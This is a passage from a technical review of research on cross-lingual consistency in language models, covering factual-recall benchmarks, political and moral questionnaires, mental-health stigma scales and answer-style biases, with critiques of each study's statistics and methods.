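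Before further training, OLMo-2 answered only 1.7 percent of the facts correctly in all twelve languages, and Qwen-2.5 answered 5.3 percent. This criterion is very strict. Even a model with 95 percent accuracy in each language would meet it for only 54 percent of the facts if its errors were independent across languages. OLMo-2 averaged 46.7 percent in the nine languages with the most training text and 37.5 percent in the other three. With independent errors, it would have answered well under 0.1 percent of the facts correctly in all twelve. The actual share is much higher, but that doesn't by itself show that the model shares knowledge between languages, because some questions are easy in all of them.

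The RankC scores were 57.3 and 62.4 out of 100. With four options, random rankings would score 38. PolyFact uses the probability of each option, so there is no sampling noise. But a small change in wording could still reverse the order of two options that are almost equally likely.

The researchers then compared four training methods:

- Supervised training shows the model the correct answer in each language.
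- DCO brings the model's probabilities for the same question closer together across languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's English answers as a guide for the other languages.
- A form of reinforcement learning called GRPO rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when all twelve are right.

The table shows the changes in percentage points, with OLMo-2 before the slash and Qwen-2.5 after it. The free-form results come from KLAR, another set of questions, for which the model writes its own answer.

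| | Accuracy in nine languages | RankC | Free-form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7 / 54.2 | 57.3 / 62.4 | 24.6 / 47.7 |
| Supervised training | +4.1 / +6.9 | −0.6 / +3.3 | +1.3 / +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +5.2 | +5.9 / +5.9 | +6.3 / −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +2.9 | +1.6 / +1.1 | +11.8 / +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.7 / +5.2 | −0.1 / +1.6 | +8.4 / +9.4 |

Accuracy and consistency can change separately. Supervised training made OLMo-2 more accurate without making it more consistent, while DCO made it more consistent with little change in accuracy. DCO also raised the share of facts that OLMo-2 got consistently wrong in all twelve languages from 1.5 to 4.1 percent. A higher RankC score doesn't guarantee more reliable answers in ordinary use. DCO raised Qwen-2.5's score by 5.9 points but did not improve its free-form answers.

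PolyFact shows which kinds of training change the scores, but not why a model fails on a particular fact in a particular language. Unlike a DIF test, it does not separately estimate how much harder a question is in one language, so its scores combine this item effect with any general weakness the model has in that language.

### When the model doesn't connect the names

A model can get a question about a person or place wrong because it doesn't recognise the name in another language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested this with 12 models, 17 languages and 2,619 facts. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", they asked the models to translate both names between each pair of languages, and separately asked for the fact in each language.

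Language pairs in which a model translated the subject's name well also had a high overlap of correct answers, with a correlation above 0.7 in all the models. A general weakness in one language could produce this result by itself, because it would make the model worse at both tasks. For single facts, when a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10 percent of the time.

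But such complete failures were rare in the stronger models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 could translate at least one of the names in nearly every case, but was right in both languages in only 64 percent of cases. Complete failures to connect the names can explain only about 1 percent of the remaining cases. The remaining cases also include facts that the model got wrong in both languages, so not all of them are contradictions between languages.

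Adding the English name to the question provides better evidence because it changes only the name. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, this raised average accuracy from 43 to 56 percent and the overlap of correct answers from 39 to 55 percent. Much of the increase in overlap follows from the higher accuracy, which alone would have raised the overlap from 27 to 39 percent if all languages had the average accuracy and errors were independent. For the largest Gemma model, the overlap rose from 78 to 83 percent.

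Piratla and colleagues made a similar change with two Gemini 2.0 models. Using the names from the original language closed 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy gap on ECLeKTic. This fits their finding about noise, since an unfamiliar form of a name could lower a model's confidence in its answer without giving it a different belief.

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, isolated the effect of the name even more strictly. They took unfinished English sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those for the all-English sentence, regardless of whether the most likely answer was correct. They also removed the subject to see how similar the predictions would be without any name.

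Names in languages less similar to English usually changed the predictions more, and a different script mattered most in two of the three model types tested. Because the rest of the sentence stays in English, these changes can't come from a mistranslated question or from answer options that sound different. But a name in Arabic script is unusual in an English sentence, and the model may be reacting partly to the mixture. The method also doesn't measure effects of the whole language, such as a habit that appears only when the instructions are in Arabic.

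### What internal activity adds

Some of these researchers looked inside the models for knowledge that did not appear in the answers. A common tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer. In one example from von Rad and colleagues, where the correct Spanish answer was "Londres", "London" ranked high in OLMo-2's later layers while "Londres" stayed low. The model may have retrieved the right city but failed to produce its Spanish name. Liu and colleagues found that adding the subject's English name raised the correct answer's ranking inside the model in several languages at once.

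This makes ignorance a less likely explanation for some wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model believes the fact in both languages, because a word can rank high in an intermediate layer through a loose association. *Fair Fact-Checking* instead uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when answering.

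Von Rad and colleagues also counted the neurons most specific to one language. After GRPO training, the number assigned to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by about a third. The method always selects the same share of all neurons, so when the number for one language rises, the numbers for others must fall. The researchers did not test whether changing these neurons would change the model's answers, and they describe the result as correlational.

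Ai and colleagues intervened by copying the activity of selected neurons from the all-English sentence into the run with the foreign name. In two types of model, this made the predictions more alike only in the larger versions. Among the Llama models, it did so in the small version but not in the large one. Where the predictions became more alike, the selected neurons evidently influence the answer. But the copied activity may carry the English answer with it, so the result doesn't show what the model believed about the foreign name before the intervention.

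### Should the answers match?

All these measures treat a difference between languages as a failure, which is reasonable for the capital of France but less so for medical advice. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. Guidelines in the United States assess fracture risk using bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty more variables. A question about how doctors assess the risk can therefore have different correct answers in English and German.

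The researchers surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose whether answers to medical questions should be consistent across languages or should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with each language. Nineteen percent of the anthropologists chose consistency, compared with 54 percent of the medical professionals and 61 percent of the language-technology researchers. Among the medical professionals, 65 percent chose consistency in Germany, 53 percent in Spain and 43 percent in the United States.

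The survey shows that professionals disagree about the general principle, but it can't show which questions they would treat differently. A respondent who wanted the same explanation of how a drug works everywhere, but local advice on screening, would have had to choose one side. The choice also linked culture to language, although a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires. Naming the country in every language version would avoid much of this problem, as with the statement about Social Security.

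Bui and colleagues put the same choice to 11 models, which answered as members of each profession in each country. The models came close to the anthropologists' views but greatly overestimated support for consistency in the other two groups. Their answers also depended on the language of the prompt. When answering as medical professionals, they chose consistency 84 percent of the time in English, 79 percent in Spanish and 69 percent in German. One question is not enough to tell whether the models portrayed the professionals differently in each language or the translations made one option more attractive.

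## Studies that give models political and moral questionnaires in several languages

Political and moral questions have no answer key, so early multilingual studies compared models with people. For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They compared the probability that one Anthropic model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. Asking in Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people in China or Turkey either. Asking in English how someone from a given country would answer did move the model's answers towards that country's.

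This result shows whose answers the model's answers resembled, but not whether its Russian and English answers matched. More recent studies directly compare a model's answers across languages.

### The Political Compass in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, four times each in English, Spanish and French. They sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The models chose from four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no midpoint. Eighteen statements count towards an economic score and 43 towards a social score. Both scores run from −10 to 10, and lower numbers mean further left on the economic scale and more libertarian on the social one.

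All five models scored on the economic left in every language, but some models' scores differed considerably between languages. GPT-3.5's score went from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French on the economic scale, and from −3.9 to 0.3 on the social scale. The social scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large moved in the opposite direction, by 2.4 and 2.0 points respectively. Qwen-2.5's scores hardly changed.

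Chance can't explain the largest shifts. The researchers recalculated each shift many times with random selections of the statements to see whether it depended on a few of them. The shifts most robust to this check were all more than twice their standard deviation across the four runs, which puts them more than four standard errors from zero.

To test whether the official translations had caused the shifts, the researchers retranslated the English statements into Spanish and French with the translation system DeepL. In Spanish, the wording of 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official translation. The shifts under the new translations correlated with the original ones at 0.94 or more for every pair of languages and both scales. Twelve of the 13 shifts that had held up before did so again, in the same direction.

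The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each is calculated from only five models and GPT-3.5's large shifts have the most influence. Without GPT-3.5, the economic correlations fall to 0.79 for Spanish against English and 0.85 for French against English, although the social ones stay above 0.93. Both sets of shifts are also calculated by subtracting the same English scores, so any chance error in those scores makes the shifts look more alike.

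The new translations left the English questionnaire unchanged, so they couldn't reveal a peculiarity in its wording. A further test could reveal one, because the researchers reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. The table shows how much further right each model scored on the economic scale in Spanish than in English.

| | Official versions | New Spanish translation | All versions reworded |
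|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.34 | −1.20 |

With the official versions, the models don't lean in any common direction in Spanish. After rewording, four of the five are at least a point further left in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5's rightward shift has disappeared. Most of this change probably comes from the English scores, since rewording moved four models' economic scores in English to the right by similar amounts, so a researcher who varied only the translations would have missed it.

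The French shifts on the social scale are much steadier. Across the official, newly translated and reworded versions, GPT-3.5 was 3.5 to 4.2 points more authoritarian in French than in English, GPT-4o was 2.0 to 2.4 points more libertarian, and Mistral Large was 1.7 to 2.3 points more libertarian. These shifts are the study's best evidence that a model's answers differ between languages for reasons beyond a particular wording.

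The results also varied with the questionnaire. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left economically in Spanish than in English on the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but of these three, only Mistral Large showed this shift on the official Political Compass.

### When the ranking of models reverses

Five models form ten pairs. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of the models in four or five of the ten pairs, depending on the language and scale. Two unrelated rankings would differ in five pairs on average, so the English ranking barely predicts the Spanish or French ranking.

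This is partly because the models hardly differ in English. The three OpenAI models are within 0.07 points of one another on the English economic scale, which is less than their variation from run to run, so their order is not reliable. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which moves from the furthest right of the five models to the furthest left. Three of those four also occur with the new translation. The Spanish and French rankings are more similar to each other on the social scale, where only one pair changes order.

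The study makes it unlikely that chance or a single faulty translation caused the largest shifts, but the models may still use the answer options differently in each language. If GPT-4o chose "strongly" more often in French, its score would move away from the centre even if it still agreed with the same statements. GPT-3.5's move towards the centre in French could come from giving similar answers whatever the statement. Agreement counts as left-wing on some items and right-wing on others, so similar answers would tend to cancel out.

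Levy Yeyati and colleagues say they did not run a full latent-variable test, and five models would be far too few for one. They report that economic and social scores correlate across models and runs at 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. The French correlation could be high mostly because GPT-3.5 scored far from the other models in that language. If that isn't the reason, economic and social views would be nearly separate in English and almost the same in French, which would be a failure of configural invariance.

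### A study that found few differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave models 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. Models could only agree or disagree with each statement.

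The researchers first tested whether 15 models gave stable answers. They used six tests, such as whether a model kept its position when they paraphrased a statement and whether it changed its answer when they negated one. They kept the six models that passed at least half of the tests on average. For each statement, they then combined six versions of it with 12 versions of the instructions, which differed in wording and in the order of the answer options. They sampled 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations, for a total of 516,240 answers per model and language.

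On a left-right scale, the models' answers did not differ significantly between English and any of the other four languages. The clearest difference was on environmental protection, which had more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. In separate tests of each model on eight policy issues, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 showed significant differences between languages, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state.

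These tests could easily miss moderate differences. Some issues had few statements (16 for migration and 19 for law and order), and the test run on each model separately did not account for the same statements appearing in every language. The regression that compared the other languages with English used Mixtral as its reference model and allowed the effect of language to vary by model. Its main coefficient for Spanish therefore describes Mixtral, not an average of all six models.

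Weeber and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives stronger evidence of shared opinions than the lack of differences between languages does. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers to statements from English-language party manifestos. The preferred answer was to agree in half the examples and disagree in the other half, so the training couldn't work just by making a model agree more often. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. If the models held separate opinions in each language, training in English should have changed only their English answers.

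The experiment shows that a new opinion spreads from English to other languages, but it doesn't rule out differences that existed before training. If a model's support for redistribution starts 0.4 lower in Spanish than in English and training raises it by 1 in both languages, the gap is still 0.4.

### Why the political studies disagree

The choice of languages can't explain the disagreement, since both studies include English, Spanish and French.

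Screening explains at most part of the difference between the two studies' results. A model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes will also seem to change with the language, and Weeber and colleagues removed such models. But GPT-3.5 passed their screening, and its position changed the most across languages in the Political Compass study. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

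How the researchers measured opinions is a more convincing explanation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used one wording at a time, so part of each gap may come from that wording, as their rewording test shows. Weeber and colleagues averaged over 72 combinations of wording and instructions, which removes most of this effect. They also reversed some of the statements and the order of the answers, so a preference for "no" or for the first option would largely cancel out. On the Political Compass, such a preference can show up as a political difference. Question content may matter too, since voting advice statements are mostly about specific policies.

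Model size is another possible factor. Weeber and colleagues mostly tested small models, and two studies that Levy Yeyati and colleagues review suggest that small models vary less between languages. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave 15 models the Political Compass in 33 languages, and smaller models were more stable. Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave it to seven open models in 14 languages, and larger models had more pairs of languages with significantly different scores. That could be because larger models give less noisy answers, which would make a gap of the same size significant more often, rather than because their views vary more.

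Each of those two studies also rules out a different rival explanation. Helwe and colleagues used machine translation, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of translation errors. They found that changing the language moved scores about two and a half times as far as telling the model to take on another nationality. This comparison favours language, because a new language changes every word the model reads, while a new nationality changes only a few. Gurgurov and colleagues used the official translations and varied the instructions around each statement in 11 ways, but didn't vary the statements themselves. In a few languages, including Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian, the models stayed closer to the centre or leaned towards the authoritarian right, a pattern that a study of five Western European languages could not have revealed.

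To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of questionnaire in the same languages and average over the same number of wordings, which none of these four studies did.

### Differences on particular questions

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, ask whether a multilingual model behaves like one polyglot who holds the same views in every language, or like many monolingual speakers, each with their own views. They used human-translated survey questions, so machine translation errors are unlikely to explain any differences between languages. They also varied the prompts.

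All the models gave the same answer to some questions in every language, but answers to other questions differed by model or by language. Larger instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall, though even the consistent ones all seemed to answer certain questions differently depending on the language.

Other political studies also found that the differences between languages vary by statement or topic. In the Political Compass study, the five statements that contributed most to the gap between Spanish and English accounted for 57 percent of the total movement on the economic scale, although they make up only 28 percent of its items. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 16 languages and 14 topics, found no fixed political lean for any language. Two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together on another.

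A total score is a poor summary of how consistent a model is across languages, because it can hide several large differences that cancel out or make two unusual items look like a general lean. Identifying the items that differ doesn't show whether the model's views or the translation caused the difference.

In the Political Compass study, faulty translations explain little of the movement in scores. The ten statements the researchers flagged for changes in meaning make up 16 percent of the questionnaire and account for 17 percent of the Spanish–English movement on the economic scale and 22 percent on the social scale, so they moved the scores only slightly more than the other statements did. Removing them did not reverse any of the Spanish–English shifts that had held up. But the researchers flagged statements by comparing the texts, which can miss differences in tone or in the context a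 word brings to mind.

### Moral dilemmas that people have also judged

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral problems in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well the models' answers matched human judgments. Three of the four datasets were machine-translated, two from English and one from Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, people in each of the six languages had judged the dilemmas separately.

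| Language | F1 on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain the English advantage, because it appears even when the model reads original text and the judges share the text's language. That is a strength of UniMoral, but the scores don't measure consistency. Suppose a model gives identical answers to ten dilemmas in English and Hindi. If the English-speaking judges agree with eight of its answers and the Hindi-speaking judges with five, it scores much worse in Hindi even though its answers are the same. A model could also score equally well in two languages by giving different answers that match each language's judges.

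The average Hindi F1 score of 0.32 is suspiciously low. If there are two possible answers and the judges chose each equally often, random guessing gives about 0.50 and always giving the same answer gives 0.33. The Hindi score is therefore more likely to come from a habit of giving the same answer regardless of the question, or from replies that the marking program could not read, than from distinct moral views in Hindi.

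The models' explanations varied less than their answers. Farid and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning of Qwen 3.5 27B, the best model on average. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was. An expert who checked 20 explanations in English and 20 in Hindi mostly agreed with the classification. But similar reasoning isn't evidence of similar judgments, because a model that always weighs consequences can still reach opposite verdicts if it weighs them differently.

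*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used a questionnaire instead of dilemmas. Four models rated the 36 statements of the MFQ-2, which cover six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and authority, in eight languages. Their answers varied considerably between languages. Unlike the Political Compass, the MFQ-2 has been tested for measurement invariance in people, and Aksoy reports that its developers showed it holds across 25 populations. That result makes a serious mistranslation less likely, but it doesn't show that the statements work the same way for a language model in Arabic and English.

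### Stigma scales in Chinese and English

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B several established questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness. They translated the items and answer options into Chinese by hand and checked the translations by back-translation. Higher average scores in this table always mean more stigma.

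| Scale | Midpoint | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How most people see former patients | 4 | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Own attitude to mental illness | 4 | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Reactions to described people | 3 | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| How most people see depression | 3.5 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Own attitude to depression | 3.5 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
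| Shame about seeking help | 3 | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Attitudes of health workers | 3 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

The Chinese score is higher in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and the two scores are equal in the other. Xu and Hu consider this consistent with research that links mental illness to shame and loss of face in Chinese societies.

The significance tests exaggerate how certain the differences are. The researchers asked each item 100 times at temperature zero and treated the nearly identical answers as independent. The scale for the model's own attitude to mental illness has 28 items, which gives 2,800 answers per language and a standard error of about 0.02, so GPT-4o's difference of 0.05 counts as significant. Treating the 28 items as the units of analysis would give a standard error of around 0.2, or somewhat less after matching each item across languages. GPT-4o's difference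 disappeared when the researchers repeated the test at temperature 1, but most of the others remained.

A tendency to choose answers near the midpoint in Chinese could also explain much of the pattern. Nearly all the English averages are below the midpoint, so moving closer to it would look like more stigma. Six of GPT-4o's seven scores are closer to the midpoint in Chinese. The exception is the scale for its own attitude to mental illness, the only one on which both models score above the midpoint in English. The tendency would lower the Chinese score on this scale, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed and Qwen3's rose by 0.15, and by 0.30 at temperature 1. The tendency therefore can't explain all of Qwen3's results, but it remains a serious possibility for GPT-4o.

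Two practical tasks offer some evidence that doesn't depend on rating scales. GPT-4o detected 47 percent of stigmatising remarks in English conversations and 43 percent in Chinese ones, while Qwen3 detected 55 percent in English and 44 percent in Chinese. Both models also underestimated the severity of depression in social media posts more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated it for 43 posts only in Chinese and for 11 only in English.

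These results could mean that the models are more tolerant of stigma in Chinese, that they are worse at recognising it, or that machine translation made the remarks sound milder. A second translation gave similar results overall, although the size of the differences varied. The tasks make it less likely that rating scales explain the whole pattern, but they don't show that the models' attitudes differ.

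### Dilemmas about Chinese social values

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents C-Voices, which contains 14,400 dilemmas about 12 values that Xu and colleagues describe as rooted in Chinese culture, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the dilemmas in Chinese, and reviewers removed the weak ones. The team then had them translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, with one reviewer checking each language. In each dilemma, one option upholds the value and the other sacrifices it. The models rated from 0 to 4 how much the option that upholds the value resembled the choice they would make.

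The main aim of the study was to change models' values by intervening in their internal activity. These are the average scores, out of 100, before any intervention:

| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

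Three of the models vary by no more than 7 points, but Mistral 7B varies by 28. The evaluation set has 2,400 dilemmas, so chance can't explain a gap that large. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county can push through a tourist development in the name of local freedom, at the risk of damaging nature. Mistral rated this choice 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. In Chinese it wrote that the environment mattered more, and in Russian that it too would stress freedom of decision and economic growth. The example was chosen for the paper to show a contrast, so it isn't typical.

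Mistral 7B learned mostly from English text and may understand long Chinese dilemmas less well, or use the scale differently, so its low Chinese score need not reflect different values. The scale labels in the paper's printed prompts are also not equivalent across languages. In Japanese, the label for 2 combines "somewhat similar" with "can't say either way", and the label for 3 is "somewhat similar" again. In English, 2 is "moderately like" or "uncertain" and 3 is "somewhat like". Such a flaw affects all 2,400 dilemmas in that language.

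The researchers also measured how likely the models were to choose the first option when shown both. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 62.6 percent in Chinese, 62.7 in English, 61.7 in Japanese and 62.2 in Russian. These averages vary by only 1 point across languages, while the model's ratings vary by almost 5. The model also appears much more favorable to the first option in its ratings than in its choices, perhaps because it would rate the second option highly as well. Despite the similar averages, its choices on individual dilemmas could still differ between languages.

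### Closeness to a country's survey average

Several studies compare a model's answers in a language with those of people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compare one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey. *Clash of Languages* tests whether its results for each language correlate with values in the same survey. These comparisons don't test whether a model is consistent across languages.

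Suppose that Americans give the statement about income differences an average rating of 3.0 and Spaniards 3.8. Here are three imaginary models:

| English rating | Spanish rating | Distance from Americans in English | Distance from Spaniards in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first and third models are equally close to the two populations, but only the first is consistent across languages. The second matches both populations perfectly, which requires changing its answer with the language. A model can't be both perfectly consistent and perfectly representative when two populations disagree.

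A language rarely corresponds to one country. *Clash of Languages* weights countries by their number of native speakers of each language, so its figure for Spanish mixes Spain with much of Latin America. A country's average also hides differences among its people, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey to compare models with people from different social backgrounds as well as different countries.

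If a model's answers repeatedly move towards the views of the people who speak the language, the training text is a plausible cause, and random translation errors are not. The evidence for such movement is mixed. The stigma scores moved in the direction that research on Chinese societies would suggest. But Durmus and colleagues found no such movement overall, and Weeber and colleagues found small differences, which did not reflect those between European populations. On UniMoral, Farid and colleagues found few links between the models' decisions and the moral values of the people who had judged the same dilemmas.

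If a model and a population read the same flawed translation, the model's answers can move clearly towards the population's without any change in its views. Suppose that Americans, Spaniards and the model all support redistribution equally and would all rate the English statement at 3.4. If the Spanish version uses "debe" and this stronger wording lowers every rating by 0.4, the Spaniards average 3.0, and so does the model when it answers in Spanish. The model then appears to have adopted Spanish views, although the translation caused the whole shift.

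## Experiments that separate a model's judgment from its way of answering

Some of the differences in the political and moral studies could come from how the models used the answer options. Survey researchers have long studied such habits in people and call them response styles. Respondents may tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence) or favour the ends or the midpoint of the scale.

In a comparison of 26 countries summarised by Harzing (2017) in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, people in Japan were the least inclined to agree and chose the midpoint most often. People in Southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than those in Northern and Western Europe. Such differences in how people answer can distort findings. A survey of 45 countries had suggested that people's experiences of love grow stronger with economic development up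 to a point and then weaken. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed the data with a model that let the preference for extreme answers differ between countries. The curve became flatter and was no longer statistically significant.

Translated answer labels may cause some of these national habits. In *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner asked 218 Dutch speakers to rate 16 unrelated statements. People whose scale ended in "volledig eens" (completely agree) chose an endpoint 4.4 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for those who saw "sterk eens" (strongly agree). Most respondents considered "volledig" the stronger word, but it is also more familiar. Back-translation can miss such differences in familiarity.

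Language can also change people's answers in ways that response styles don't explain. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, had students in 14 countries answer in either English or their native language, then standardised each student's answers to remove differences in scale use. Average answers still differed between languages in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values, but in only 5 of 21 on neutral questions about choosing courses. Translation errors alone would probably have affected both kinds of question.

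Language models have their own response styles. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose an extreme answer 27 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 mini did so 2.4 percent of the time. Every model in the study chose the midpoint at least as often as people did.

### Asking about the same act in two wordings

Huang and colleagues designed their study of moral questions to separate judgments from answering habits. They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, short stories about things people had done. There were up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. The researchers machine-translated the stories but wrote the questions separately in each language. They collected 1.1 million replies, varying four things:

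| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Form of the question | "Was what Finn did wrong?", "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", "wrong or right?", "wrong, or not?" |
| Wording | The question names one term, such as "wrong", or its opposite, "right" |
| Required answer | Any sentence, one opening with a verdict such as "wrong", one opening with "yes" or "no", or just a letter assigned to a full statement |
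| Reading of the reply | A fixed rule reads the first word or the letter, or another language model reads the whole sentence |

To combine the two wordings, they chose a reference statement, such as "What Finn did was wrong". In their notation, q_p is the share of replies that assert this statement when the question names "wrong", and q_np is the share that assert it when the question names "right". The judgment s and the wording bias b are

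s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" in 60 percent of runs and "no" to "Was it right?" in 80 percent. Both answers assert that the act was wrong, so q_p = 0.6 and q_np = 0.8. Then

s = (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7

b = (0.6 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.1

The model judges the act wrong 70 percent of the time and has a slight preference for "no". It answers "yes" to one question 60 percent of the time and to the other 20 percent of the time. The average is 40 percent, 10 points below half, and b always equals this difference.

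Now suppose that both shares are 0.7 in German. The judgment is the same as in English, but a researcher who asked only "Was it wrong?" would find 60 percent in English and 70 percent in German, which would make the model look stricter in German. Asking only "Was it right?" would make it look 10 points more lenient in German.

The value of s can be misleading without b. A model that is undecided and answers at random has q_p = q_np = 0.5, so s is 0.5 and b is 0. A model that always says "no" has q_p = 0 and q_np = 1, so s is also 0.5, but b is −0.5. In the second case, the answers contain no information about the model's judgment. Such rigid answers occurred in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026), where a small model forced to choose between two options gave almost all the probability to one option for 17 of 18 pairs of questions.

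Huang and colleagues measured two further habits using the letter answers. These are the averages for plain questions, on the same scale as b:

| Habit | Average | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "yes" (negative values mean "no") | −0.11 | −0.19 and −0.05 |
| Choosing the statement listed second | +0.05 | +0.01 and +0.12 |
| Choosing the statement that repeats the question's term | +0.08 | +0.02 and +0.20 |

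A model with the last habit leans towards the answer that repeats the judgment named in the question, such as "It was wrong" when the question names "wrong". Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove this preference, so a researcher has to reverse the question's wording as well.

The average judgments depended mainly on the model. In the four languages with the most stories, differences between models accounted for 84 percent of the variance in average judgments when models answered with letters, while language alone accounted for little. The preference for "no" is mostly specific to the combination of model and language, so a difference between languages is more likely to come from this preference in simple yes/no scores than in balanced scores.

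### A preference for "no" that may be something else

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also reports a preference for "no", but only in English. Braun tested five models on nine classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked "Is this clause valid?" or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid.

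In English, all five models said "no" to the plain and "agree" questions more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. Four of them also did this on the "disagree" question. Braun concluded that models prefer the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

The counts don't support this conclusion. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" stands for "valid", the first option, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with how often the model chose that option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version but said "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Applying the formula for b to Braun's counts for the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives:

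| | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.13 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.16 |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English, and GPT-4o has almost no preference. The models moved away from the first option in all the English yes/no versions, whether that required a "yes" or a "no". The neutral prompt always listed this option first, so a preference for whichever option came first could have inflated its count there.

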